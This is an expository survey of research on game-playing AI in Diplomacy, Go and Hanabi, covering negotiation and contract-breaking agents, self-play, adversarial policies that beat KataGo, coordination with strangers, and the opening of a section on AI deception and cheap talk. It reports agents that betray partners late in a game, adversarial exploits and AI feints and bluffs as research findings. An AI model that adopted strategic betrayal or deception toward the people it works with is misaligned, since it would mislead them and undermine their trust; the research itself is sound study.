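An annual competition for automated negotiators included Diplomacy in 2017 and 2018, before DipNet. Entrants wrote negotiating modules for a program that could already move its units. Dave de Jonge and colleagues reported in *The Challenge of Negotiation in the Game of Diplomacy* (2018) that no entry in either year did significantly better than the same program without negotiation. The organisers' experiments also indicated that coalitions and coordination do matter in the game, so the negotiating modules seemed to be at fault.

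DipNet's opponents included Albert, an older program with hand-written rules that forms alliances and tracks trust even when nobody can send messages. One copy of DipNet won 28.9% of its games against six copies of Albert, about twice an equal share, while one copy of Albert won 5.8% against six copies of DipNet. DipNet had no separate rules for trust, so any advantage Albert gained from its trust rules did not make up for DipNet's better play.

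Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, had more success. They started with programs that Anthony and colleagues had trained, which already played well without communicating. They left the programs' style of play unchanged and added a way to make contracts about the next turn. Each contract was between two players and restricted the orders each could give. At first the researchers made every contract binding, unlike in the real game, to see how much negotiation was worth when nobody could break an agreement.

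They tried two systems.

1. *Mutual Proposal.* Each program may offer peace to any other, and peace takes effect if both offer it. Neither may then move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold one of the other's supply centres, or help anyone else to do so. To decide whether to offer peace, a program simulates the next turn many times with and without the contract, and compares its estimated chances of winning.

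2. *Propose-Choose.* Each program may propose one contract to every other program, setting out the exact orders that all their units will give. Each then chooses one contract from all those it has proposed or received. A contract takes effect only if both parties choose it, so a program can have at most one partner per turn.

Propose-Choose resembles the majority game, because programs compete for partners. A program that proposes a selfish contract will probably see the other side choose someone else's. To find contracts that both sides might accept, Kramár and colleagues used the Nash bargaining solution, a rule for dividing the gains from a deal. If two players' chances of winning would be d₁ and d₂ with a deal and e₁ and e₂ without one, the rule selects the deal with the largest product

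(d₁ − e₁)(d₂ − e₂),

provided that both players gain.

Each player's chance of winning without a particular deal depends on what other deals that player could make. In the following made-up example, Austria and Germany would each have a 10% chance of winning if neither made any deal. The last column shows what happens if Russia then offers Germany a deal that would raise Germany's chance to 13%.

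| Possible deal | Austria's chance | Germany's chance | Product at first | Product after Russia's offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours Austria | 16% | 12% | 6 × 2 = 12 | Germany refuses |
| Equal | 14% | 14% | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Favours Germany | 12% | 16% | 2 × 6 = 12 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

The best deal between Austria and Germany is equal at first but favours Germany after Russia's offer, so Germany gains without moving a unit. Kramár and colleagues' programs estimate such alternatives by finding the deal that each pair of players would probably make and updating everyone's prospects accordingly. They can consider only a sample of the possible contracts, because a turn has between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal combinations of orders.

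Kramár and colleagues played 10,000 games for each mixture of negotiating and silent programs. Negotiators using Propose-Choose won up to 2.49 times as often as silent programs, and those using Mutual Proposal won up to 56% more often. Their advantage grew with the number of negotiators in the game, as one would expect if it came from their dealings with each other.

The conditions favoured the negotiators. They all valued deals by the same method, so they were likely to agree on which deals were good. In Propose-Choose they also knew which players were silent and did not waste offers on them. The experiment shows that coordination greatly helps programs that can arrange it, which fits de Jonge and colleagues' view of the game. It does not show that the same programs could reach agreements with people, or with negotiators that somebody else had built.

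### What happens when programs break contracts

Kramár and colleagues then let programs break their contracts, as Diplomacy players can, and built two kinds of deviator. Simple Deviators sign contracts and then choose their orders as if they had signed nothing. Conditional Deviators compute their best orders on the assumption that their partner will comply, and break the contract whenever this appears to increase their chance of winning.

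Both kinds of deviator, the programs that broke contracts, beat the honest programs that always kept them. Conditional Deviators won two or three times as often as the honest programs. An honest program was especially easy to exploit because it committed to certain orders and kept making contracts with the same deviator in later turns.

The researchers next tried two defences. Binary Negotiators refuse to deal with a program that has broken a contract with them, for the rest of the game. Sanctioning Agents go further and try to damage the offender. A Sanctioning Agent normally chooses the orders that maximise its own estimated chance of winning, Vᵢ. After program j breaks a contract with it, it maximises

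Vᵢ − αVⱼ

instead. The number α sets how much the agent cares about hurting the offender, and the researchers set it at 1, so that lowering the offender's chance by one percentage point was worth as much as raising its own by one.

Refusing to deal with deviators removed much of their advantage, and in some mixtures of players all of it. Sanctions worked better. When most players were Sanctioning Agents, Conditional Deviators won less often than the Sanctioning Agents did. Programs that used either defence treated each other exactly as the original honest programs had, so they kept the benefits of negotiation.

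A Conditional Deviator makes enemies early because it breaks contracts for even the slightest gain. Kramár and colleagues therefore also built a Learned Deviator, which keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. They tried many thresholds for both conditions, playing more than 40,000 games per setting, and kept the thresholds with which the agent won most often against six Sanctioning Agents.

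| Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts it honoured | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| How much more often it won than a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of its first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 | 110 |
| Share of games with a breach that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The best Learned Deviator was almost completely honest, and its few betrayals came near the end of the game. It won more than half of the games in which it broke a contract, but it might have won many of them anyway, because it broke contracts only when it was in a position to benefit and its partners were weak. Its overall advantage of 1.0 to 1.7% is a better guide to how much the option of betrayal helped.

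Kramár and colleagues point out that human players also sometimes keep their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game. Nobody programmed the Learned Deviator to copy this, but the researchers did choose to base its betrayals on two conditions, a large gain and weak opponents. The search only set the threshold for each. The similarity is still interesting, because the search could have produced thresholds that led to frequent cheating or none at all.

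The honesty also depended on Sanctioning Agents punishing deviators whether or not it helped them win. In *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (2022), Bachrach and Kramár describe such an agent as "an opponent with a grudge". Punishing a deviator can mean passing up better moves, so a program trained only to win might learn to ignore some deviations, or to deviate occasionally itself. Kramár and colleagues tested this and found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was close to an equilibrium but not in one. They suggest that playing several games against the same opponents, or recording each player's reputation, might make cooperation more stable. In their experiments, an agent punished only players who had broken a contract with it, and did not carry the punishment into later games.

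These programs' alliances were also simpler than human ones. Every contract covered two players and a single turn, so a long alliance was a series of separate deals. A program could not promise to help next year in return for help now, propose a three-way pact against a leader, or tell one player about another's plans. Since the agreements were in a formal notation, it was also always clear whether a player had broken one.

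### Whether Hanabi or Go could measure the same things

Researchers could easily adapt DipNet's effective ratio to Hanabi, for example by measuring the share of hints that lead a teammate to play the right card. This would be a useful measure of coordination, but a low score would always mean that somebody had made a mistake or misunderstood a hint, whereas a Diplomacy player may withhold support because the other player has become a threat. Go could have no equivalent measure because one player's moves cannot support the other's.

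Kramár and colleagues' methods can be applied to all three games on paper, and the formulas show what would change.

| | Hanabi | Go | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining: (d₁ − e₁)(d₂ − e₂) | Both players gain equally, so the best deal is simply the best plan | One player's gain is the other's loss, so no deal helps both | Some deals help both, and they divide the gains differently |
| Punishment with α = 1: Vᵢ − Vⱼ | Always zero, since both get the same score | The same aim as trying to win | A different aim from trying to win |

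Contracts could still be useful in Hanabi, where two strangers could raise their score considerably by agreeing on what a hint means. A player would break that agreement only by accident or because a move better for both players had turned up. In Go, a player who wanted to punish the opponent would play exactly as before. Neither game requires a player to decide, as the Sanctioning Agent must, how much of its own chance of winning to give up to hurt someone who broke a promise.

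Researchers can also study these choices in Gifting, a chip game that Hughes and colleagues designed. Its players also have to find a partner and risk being cheated, and researchers can easily see who has given chips to whom. But every chip is worth the same throughout the game, whereas a Diplomacy player's value as an ally changes as units move and centres change hands. A program that chose the right partner in the first year of Diplomacy may need a different one by the fifth.

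## What agents learn by playing themselves

A program that trains only by playing copies of itself gets no practice with other players. This does surprisingly little harm in Go, but in Hanabi and seven-player Diplomacy, such a program can play superbly with its copies and badly with almost anyone else. The difference comes from a mathematical property of two-player zero-sum games such as Go.

### The minimax guarantee

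In a two-player zero-sum game, let u(a, b) be the first player's average payoff when the players use policies a and b. The second player gets −u(a, b), so the first wants u to be high and the second wants it to be low.

A cautious first player can choose the policy with the best worst case. This guarantees an average of at least

max over a of [min over b of u(a, b)].

A cautious second player can hold the first to an average of at most

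min over b of [max over a of u(a, b)].

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two numbers are equal in any finite game of this kind if the players may choose at random. Game theorists call the number the minimax value. In rock-paper-scissors it is zero. A player who picks each option with probability one third breaks even on average against anybody, including an opponent who knows the policy. The drawback is that this player does no better against someone who always picks rock.

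When both players use equilibrium policies, the result is the minimax value. Bard and colleagues add that different equilibria are interchangeable. Suppose one laboratory trains a pair of policies (a, b), another trains a pair (a′, b′), and both pairs are equilibria. Then

u(a, b) ≥ u(a′, b) ≥ u(a′, b′) ≥ u(a, b′) ≥ u(a, b).

The first and third steps hold because the first player can't gain by changing policy alone. The second and fourth hold because the second player, who wants u to be low, can't either. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all the numbers in it are equal. The first laboratory's policy a therefore does exactly as well against the second laboratory's b′ as against the opponent it trained with, even though a and b′ have never played each other.

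Self-play does not always reach an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always learns the best reply to its latest version may go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. One remedy is fictitious play, in which each player chooses the best reply to the average of the other's past play. In two-player zero-sum games, these averages converge to an equilibrium.

### Ten levers

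*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple game to show how the guarantee fails when players have to cooperate. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, both get the points it is worth, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers, here called A to I, are worth 1 point each, and the last, J, is worth 0.9. The table shows three of the ten.

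| | Partner pulls A | Partner pulls B | Partner pulls J |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent pulls A** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent pulls B** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent pulls J** | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

A program that trains with a copy of itself soon settles on one of the nine better levers and scores 1 every time. Another program, trained separately, does the same. If the two have settled on different levers, they score 0 when paired. Since each is equally likely to settle on any of the nine, two separately trained programs average 1/9, or about 0.11.

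Each program has found an exact equilibrium, which is perfect when its partner has learned the same lever, so more training would not help. The chain of inequalities fails because its second and fourth steps assume that the second player wants a low payoff.

Strangers can do much better by pulling J. It pays slightly less, but it is the only lever both can pick out from the description of the game. People might coordinate on lever C instead if it were painted red or stood nearest the door. Hu and colleagues exclude such clues to see what two designers could achieve if their programs shared only the rules.

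Their method, Other-Play, changes what a program tries to maximise. In ordinary self-play with two policies, π₁ and π₂, the aim is to maximise

score(π₁, π₂).

In Other-Play it is to maximise the average, over every relabelling φ that leaves the game unchanged, of

score(π₁, φ(π₂)).

In the lever game, φ can shuffle levers A to I but must keep J fixed. A program that pulls A now matches its partner only one time in nine, whereas one that pulls J always scores 0.9. When Hu and colleagues ran both methods 30 times, the self-play programs scored 1 in training but failed when paired with each other, while the Other-Play programs scored 0.9 in both settings.

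### Go programs and opponents trained to beat them

The program AlphaGo, which began beating human champions in 2016, learned partly from human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, reports that self-play proved faster than training first on grandmasters' games.

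KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns in a similar way. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search then uses the network to look ahead and choose a better move. After each batch of games, the network learns to imitate the search's choices and to predict the results, which makes the next search stronger.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each attacker played a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could also use KataGo's network to predict what KataGo would do in any position. The researchers began with weak early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

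The best attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and fail to detect that the ring was about to be captured. KataGo lost 72% of games even when it searched ten million positions per move. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several other leading programs.

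Yet the attacker was a poor Go player. Amateurs beat it easily, even though it beat KataGo, which beat professionals.

The minimax guarantee means that an exact equilibrium policy could not lose like this. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, but KataGo's network only approximates one, and the approximation can be very poor in positions that rarely come up in self-play. Beating every known opponent doesn't show that a program has reached an exact equilibrium.

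Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined whether better training could close the gap. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, they tested three defences and then trained new attackers against each.

| Defence | Result against newly trained attackers |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developer added positions from known attacks to its training | One attacker won 91% of games at 512 positions per move; another won 56% at 65,536 against a later version |
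| Nine alternating rounds of training an attacker and a defender | One attacker won 81% at 512 positions per move; another won 42% at 65,536 |
| A different type of neural network, trained from scratch | The attacker won 78% at 65,536 positions per move |

Each defence worked against the attacks it had already faced. In the nine-round experiment, defenders that had trained against the previous attacker usually won more than 95% of games against it. But each time, the researchers found a new attack, usually another version of the ring.

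The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games in the second experiment won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, another attacker's success rate against KataGo fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as many positions.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause, since a program whose only opponent chooses moves exactly as it does may never explore such positions. Their third experiment ruled out another possible cause, the type of network that most Go programs use, but a weakness of neural networks in general remains possible.

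All these attackers had access to a copy of KataGo and trained specifically to beat it. The program easily beats strong players it has never faced, without needing information about how they play.

### Hanabi programs that cannot play with each other

A Hanabi program can score about 24 out of 25 with a copy of itself and fail with a partner trained by the same method. Bard and colleagues found that their learning programs developed habits that made them unreliable with new partners, and Hu and colleagues later measured the problem in two-player games.

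Researchers trained 12 Hanabi programs with the Simplified Action Decoder, a strong existing method, using three random starting points for each of four network designs. They then paired each program with every other for 10,000 games per pairing. They repeated the experiment with Other-Play, with an additional training task, and with both. In the additional task, the program learned to predict whether each of its cards was playable, safe to discard or unknown.

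| Training method | Score with the partner from training | Average score with the other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With the additional task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with familiar partners are almost identical, so they don't predict how well each program will play with a stranger. In one pair from the basic method, the first program used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but the second understood it as "play your second card". Either convention works if both players follow it.

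Other-Play works in Hanabi because the game's five colours can be relabelled in 120 ways without changing the rules. During training, each player sees the colours under a different relabelling, so a hint that looks red to one player may look blue to the other. A convention such as "red means play your first card" no longer works, and the players have to rely on what the hints reveal about the cards.

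Some private conventions survive the shuffling of colours. One Other-Play program used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card, a convention that works however the colours are relabelled.

The additional task alone raised the average score with unfamiliar partners from 2.52 to 17.65, more than Other-Play alone did. The size of the drop therefore depends heavily on how a program is trained, but even the programs with both improvements lost about two points when they changed partners.

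Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to each play one game with an Other-Play program and one with a leading self-play program. The players knew Hanabi but were not experts. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play program and 9.15 with the self-play program, counting the cards on the stacks even when the team lost its third life. Teams lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play program and 85% with the self-play program. On the same deck, the Other-Play program scored higher 15 times, tied twice and scored lower three times.

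The self-play program in this test averaged 20.99 with programs that differed from it only in their random starting point, but less than half that with people. Programs that share a design may share habits that human players don't have, so playing well with other programs doesn't prove that a program will play well with people.

Other methods have since produced similar improvements. One is k-level reasoning, which starts with a very simple player and trains each new level to play well with the level below. Hu and colleagues got poor results with it, as their fifth level scored 7.22 with a copy of itself and 2.04 with unfamiliar partners. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) made it work by training all the levels at the same time instead of one after another. Unlike Other-Play, their method doesn't need a list of the game's symmetries,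 which can be very hard to compute.

### Diplomacy programs that start from human games

The first strong Diplomacy programs to improve through self-play or search started by imitating people, so they did not have to invent their own conventions. DipNet had shown that imitation worked well and that further training by self-play added little. Two groups, both working on the silent version of the game, then found better ways to build on imitation.

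Anthony and colleagues had to deal with the enormous number of possible orders. Their method, Sampled Best Response, considers only a small sample:

1. A network suggests several complete sets of orders for one player, c₁, c₂, and so on.
2. The program draws B sets of orders that the other six players might give.
3. It calculates the position that would follow from each combination, and a second network estimates its value.
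4. It chooses the suggestion with the highest average value.

If bₖ is the k-th sample of the other players' orders and V is the estimated value of the resulting position, the average for suggestion c is

Q(c) = [V(c, b₁) + V(c, b₂) + ... + V(c, b_B)] ÷ B.

The program plays many games in this way, trains its networks to imitate the improved choices, and repeats the process. Anthony and colleagues tried three versions. The first always responds to its latest policy. The second and third approximate fictitious play. The second learns an average of all the responses so far, and the third responds to a random earlier version of the other players.

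Which version scored best depended on its opponents. Against six copies of DipNet, the version that learned an average scored 26.4% and the version that responded to earlier versions scored 19.4%. An equal share among seven players is 14.3%. Against six copies of the responding version, the averaging version scored 4.5%, while a separately trained copy of the responding version scored 12.7%. The strongest opponent the researchers could design scored 48% against six copies of one of their programs. The researchers did not test their programs against people.

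SearchBot, a program by Gray and colleagues, does more of its computation during play. Its "blueprint" network learned to imitate human players from 46,148 games. On each turn, the blueprint suggests likely orders for all seven powers. SearchBot then looks for an equilibrium among those orders, assuming that everyone will follow the blueprint afterwards.

SearchBot finds this equilibrium with a procedure called regret matching. It simulates the turn hundreds or thousands of times and keeps a running total, called the regret, of how much better each possible set of orders would have done than its current policy. It then chooses orders with probability proportional to their positive regrets. If three sets of orders have regrets of 6, 3 and −2, it picks them with probabilities 2/3, 1/3 and 0. In two-player zero-sum games, the average policy over the simulations converges to a Nash equilibrium.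 In Diplomacy, which has seven players, the procedure guarantees only a weaker kind of equilibrium, so nobody could be sure in advance that it would work.

SearchBot played 116 anonymous games on a popular Diplomacy website and scored 26.6%, nearly twice an equal share among seven players. It ranked 17th of 901 players in the site's ratings for the silent game. Gray and colleagues also invited the top two finishers from the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses by playing alone against six copies of the same program. The experts played 35 games against each program and averaged 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the blueprint and 5.7% against SearchBot.

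The human data probably helps solve SearchBot's lever problem. When Gray and colleagues ran the search separately for different players, the results were about as compatible as if they had come from one search. All the players used the same blueprint, which had already narrowed the choice to orders that people might give.

### DORA in two-player Diplomacy

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program, DORA, without human data. It started with random networks and learned only by playing itself, in both the seven-player game and a popular two-player version, France against Austria, which keeps the usual map, orders and winning condition.

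DORA also looks for an equilibrium on each turn by regret matching, and it learns from what it finds. If V(s) is the estimated value of position s, the program updates it by the rule

V(s) ← (1 − α)V(s) + α[r + γ × (average value of the next position at the equilibrium)].

Here α sets how fast the estimate changes, r is any reward received on the way, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The equilibrium covers only the sets of orders that a second network suggests, and a program that begins at random may never find a good set. In one position, only two of Austria's possible sets of orders would dislodge a crucial French army, and the chance of drawing either at random was about one in a million. DORA therefore makes small changes to the sets it already rates highly, altering the orders of neighbouring units together. If a new set does better against the current equilibrium, the program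 adds it to the list and recalculates the equilibrium.

DORA, which trained without any human games, beat top human players in the two-player version of Diplomacy. The players could practise against it as much as they liked before the 26 official games. DORA won all 13 games it played as Austria and scored 78% overall after a statistical correction for luck.

DORA was no closer to an exact equilibrium than KataGo. When the researchers trained programs specifically to beat it, the best won 90.5% of games. Much as in Go, self-play in two-player Diplomacy produced a program that could beat excellent players it had never met but lost to an opponent trained to exploit it.

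### DORA among six strangers

The seven-player results look quite different. In the next table, one copy of the program on the left plays six copies of another. The "human-started" program uses DORA's learning method but starts with networks trained on human games, and keeps using one of them to suggest the orders during training.

| One copy of | Against six DipNets | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs |
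|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | 3.2% or 7.5% (separate training runs) |
| Human-started program | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% |

These scores divide the points from each draw in proportion to the square of each player's number of centres. If three survivors hold 10, 10 and 14 centres, the first two get about a quarter of the points each and the third gets about half. An equal share for seven players is still 14.3%.

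One DORA playing against six SearchBots scored 11.0%, and one SearchBot playing against six DORAs scored 1.1%. Both scores are below an equal share, which is about 14.3%. Ranking the two programs from weak to strong can't explain both results, because the stronger one should have done well against six copies of the weaker one.

The last figure in DORA's row is even harder to explain by differences in strength. Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA twice by the same method, starting from different random numbers. A single copy from either run scored well below an equal share against six copies from the other. The problem is the same as in the lever game, on a much larger scale. Two powers that attack a third have to agree on where to attack, which unit will move and which will support it. Each choice can be an equilibrium, and each training run may settle on a different one.

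Another possible explanation is that DORA, like KataGo, plays badly in positions that rarely come up among its own copies, without any clash of conventions. The experiment can't rule this out, and both problems may have contributed. But the two-player version of DORA also faced unfamiliar human styles and did very well, so unfamiliar positions seem unlikely to explain the whole difference. Bakhtin and colleagues call their results the first strong evidence that Diplomacy has multiple equilibria.

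DORA could still do well against some unfamiliar players. It scored 22.8% against six DipNets, well above an equal share of 14.3%, perhaps because DipNet makes enough tactical mistakes for a strong player to profit without help. DORA did worst among strong players whose style of play differed from its own.

Starting from human games helped only with some partners. The program that started from them scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, more than three times DORA's score, but 3.2% against six DORAs. Human data gave it conventions shared with other programs that had learned from people, but these didn't help among players that had developed different ones.

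### Keeping a program close to human play

Even a program that starts from human play can gradually drift away from human conventions during self-play, as Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They give language as the clearest example. A program that learned from scratch to exchange messages with copies of itself would almost certainly not end up using English.

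Their program, Diplodocus, pays a penalty for straying from human play. The basic method, called piKL, starts with an "anchor" policy τ that imitates people. Player i then tries to maximise

uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ),

where πᵢ is the player's own policy and π₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's. The first term is the expected score. The second measures how far the policy is from the anchor:

D(π ‖ τ) = the sum over all actions a of π(a) log[π(a) ÷ τ(a)].

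This distance, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two policies are the same. It is large if the program often does things that people rarely do. The number λ sets the price of each unit of distance. After many rounds of calculation, the policy approaches

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ),

where Q(a) is the average score the program expects from action a.

A made-up example shows the effect of λ. Suppose France has two plans, and people choose plan A 90% of the time and plan B 10%. France expects a score of 0.20 from A and 0.25 from B, and for simplicity these values stay fixed.

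| λ | Chance of plan A | Chance of plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 10.5% |
| 0.1 | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| 0.01 | 5.7% | 94.3% |
| 0.001 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

France plays almost exactly as people do when λ is high and takes the better plan nearly every time when λ is low. Even with a low λ, the anchor still influences the choice between two plans that are about equally good. In the lever game, that influence would be enough to make a program pull whichever of the nine levers people prefer.

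People differ in how well they play, so when Diplodocus predicts what the players will do, it draws λ at random from values between 0.0001 and 0.1, treating some players as cautious imitators and others as expert calculators. It chooses its own orders with λ at 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it uses 0.01. It therefore predicts roughly human play from the others and responds with orders close to its own best.

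Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and everyone was anonymous. The players knew that one opponent was a program but not which one. The organisers paid people by the hour rather than by results to give them less reason to collude.

| Program | Average score over 50 games | Standard error |
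|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, trained with stronger anchoring | 27% | 4% |
| Diplodocus, trained with weaker anchoring | 26% | 4% |
| Best response to imitated human play | 23% | 4% |
| DORA | 13% | 3% |

The two versions of Diplodocus outscored every human who played more than two games, and came first and third in a rating that adjusted for opponents' strength. DORA came 32nd out of 43. Its 13% score was close to an equal share, so it was roughly average among these players, though its two-player version had beaten some of the best players.

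Each program played only 50 games, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the results don't conclusively show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or even than the third-place program. That program was trained to maximize its results against imitations of human players, with no penalty for its own moves. Both programs use a model of how people play, so the tournament is stronger evidence for having such a model than for any particular way of using it.

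A larger series of games between programs showed clearer differences between them. Against a mixed group of earlier programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, the best response to imitated play scored 18%, and DORA scored 13%. A program that started from human play but could then drift away from it scored 15%, barely above DORA. Its predictions of human moves also became less accurate as it trained, while the predictions of the more strongly anchored Diplodocus stayed accurate.

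Three expert players also judged the tournament games without knowing which program was which. Each considered one of the Diplodocus versions the strongest and chose one of them as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

### Ordinary strangers

Programs with excellent self-play results failed badly against a new opponent in Go and with a new partner in Hanabi, but the two games differed in how unusual the new player had to be to cause the failure.

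| Game | Result with ordinary strangers | Result against opponents trained to beat the program |
|---|---|---|
| Go | KataGo beats professionals | KataGo loses more than 97% of games |
| Two-player Diplomacy | DORA scores 78% against top humans | DORA loses about 90% of games |
| Hanabi | The basic method's score falls from 23.97 to 2.52 | Does not arise, since partners share the score |
| Seven-player Diplomacy | A lone DORA scores 7.5% or less among copies from another training run | An attacker scores at least 42% against six imitations of SearchBot |

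Researchers had to train an opponent specifically to make KataGo fail, but a Hanabi program or a seven-player DORA failed when it played with agents from a second run of the same training. A player who needs help from others has to know what kind of help to expect, while a Go player can exploit an unfamiliar opponent's habits.

Diplomacy and Hanabi therefore both differ from Go in their dependence on partners, but they may need different ways of handling it. Other-Play relies on Hanabi's interchangeable colours, and the Diplomacy map has nothing comparable, because swapping France with Turkey would change both countries' neighbours and prospects. Bakhtin and colleagues observe that methods that avoid human data, including Other-Play and the later Off-Belief Learning, had worked in simplified settings but had not matched people in large cooperative ones. Diplodocus instead learned its conventions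 from human games.

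## When lying can work

Diplodocus played no-press Diplomacy, in which players can't send messages, so it never had to assess other players' claims. In full-press Diplomacy, players can tell each other anything, and a lie helps the liar only if the listener acts on it. How much a listener should believe depends largely on how closely the two players' interests align.

### What counts as deception

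Deceiving people means making them believe something false for one's own advantage. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception more broadly, as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others" to achieve some outcome other than telling the truth. They leave out intentions because it is hard to say whether a program has any. Instead, they ask whether people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human.

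The broader definition seems to cover the finesse in Hanabi, in which Ann misled Cara to help the team. Under the narrower definition, the finesse is a way of coordinating, and Cara would have agreed to it in advance.

A few other things are easy to confuse with lying.

- *A bluff* is an action that suggests something false, such as a large bet on a weak poker hand. It costs chips when it fails, so it is not cheap talk.
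- *A broken promise* may have been a lie from the start, but the player may also have changed plans or written down the wrong order.
- *A changed plan* begins honestly. Germany promises to stay out of Burgundy, means it, and then hears that France is about to attack Munich. If Germany changes its orders and tells France nothing, its honest promise has become misleading.
- *A misleading truth* deceives without any false statement. *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, a study of Cicero by Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues, mentions top Diplomacy players who work this way.

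Bluffing works even between players whose interests are completely opposed. Suppose a poker pot holds 10 chips and a player bets another 10. The opponent risks 10 chips to win 20 by calling. If one such bet in three is a bluff, calling wins 20 chips a third of the time and loses 10 otherwise, so it breaks even. The opponent cannot profit by always calling or always folding, and some bluffs will succeed. Park and colleagues count poker bluffs as deception, along with the feints of AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II that sent troops to places it was not going to attack.

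Poker and Diplomacy both test deception. Go offers much less room for it, because neither player has hidden information and the best reply to a move depends only on the stones on the board. Unlike poker, full-press Diplomacy also tests deception through messages that have no direct effect on the game.

### Why complete opponents ignore each other

Suppose Ann announces before a round of rock-paper-scissors that she will play rock. If Ben believed her, he would play paper, and Ann could win with scissors. Ben can work this out, so he ignores her. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the 2022 paper that introduced Cicero, states that communication has no value in purely adversarial games such as chess, Go and poker.

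Talk is very useful in the game with ten levers. If one player can say "A" beforehand, both pull A and score 1, instead of settling for lever J and 0.9. The speaker has no reason to lie, since a lie would lose both of them the point.

Diplomacy players usually have partly shared and partly opposed interests. Germany may warn France about an Italian attack because it wants France to survive, or because it wants French armies to be far from Munich. France therefore has reason to listen to the warning but treat it with caution.

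### How much a biased speaker can say

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out what such a speaker can get across in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their best-known example, the speaker knows a number t, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The speaker sends a message, and the listener then chooses a number y. Their payoffs are

listener: −(y − t)²

speaker: −(y − t − b)²

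The listener wants y to equal t, while the speaker wants it to equal t + b, so a larger b means their interests conflict more.

In Diplomacy, t could be the strength of an Italian threat that Germany knows about and France doesn't. France decides how much of its army to send south, and Germany wants it to send slightly more than France needs to.

Germany can't credibly report the exact number t. If France believed every number, Germany would add b to it, and France would learn to subtract b. Reporting a rough category can work, because Germany could then exaggerate only by claiming a higher category, which might lead France to send far more armies south than even Germany wants.

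Suppose the messages divide the range from 0 to 1 at boundaries a₁, a₂, and so on. France responds to each message with the midpoint of its range. When the threat is exactly at a boundary aᵢ, Germany must be equally happy with the messages on either side, so its ideal response, aᵢ + b, must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

aᵢ + b = ½ [(aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ)/2 + (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2].

Rearranging gives

aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b,

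so each range is longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N messages and the shortest range has length L, the lengths add up to

NL + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

L has to be positive, so N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 1/20, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so Germany can send at most three distinguishable messages.

| Germany's message | Actual threat | France's response |
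|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

Germany always wants France to send more, so "high" must cover more than half the range to remain believable. The talk still helps both players, cutting France's average squared error from 0.083 with no information to 0.016 and improving Germany's payoff by the same amount.

With b = 1/4, the left-hand side for two messages is exactly 1, which is too large, so only one message is possible. Germany sends that message whatever the threat, so France learns nothing from it. Germany and France still have some common interest, but not enough for cheap talk to work. As b approaches zero, the number of possible messages grows without limit.

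These are upper limits because cheap talk, like Hanabi hints, can also fail when nobody listens and so nobody bothers to say anything meaningful.

### How lies succeed

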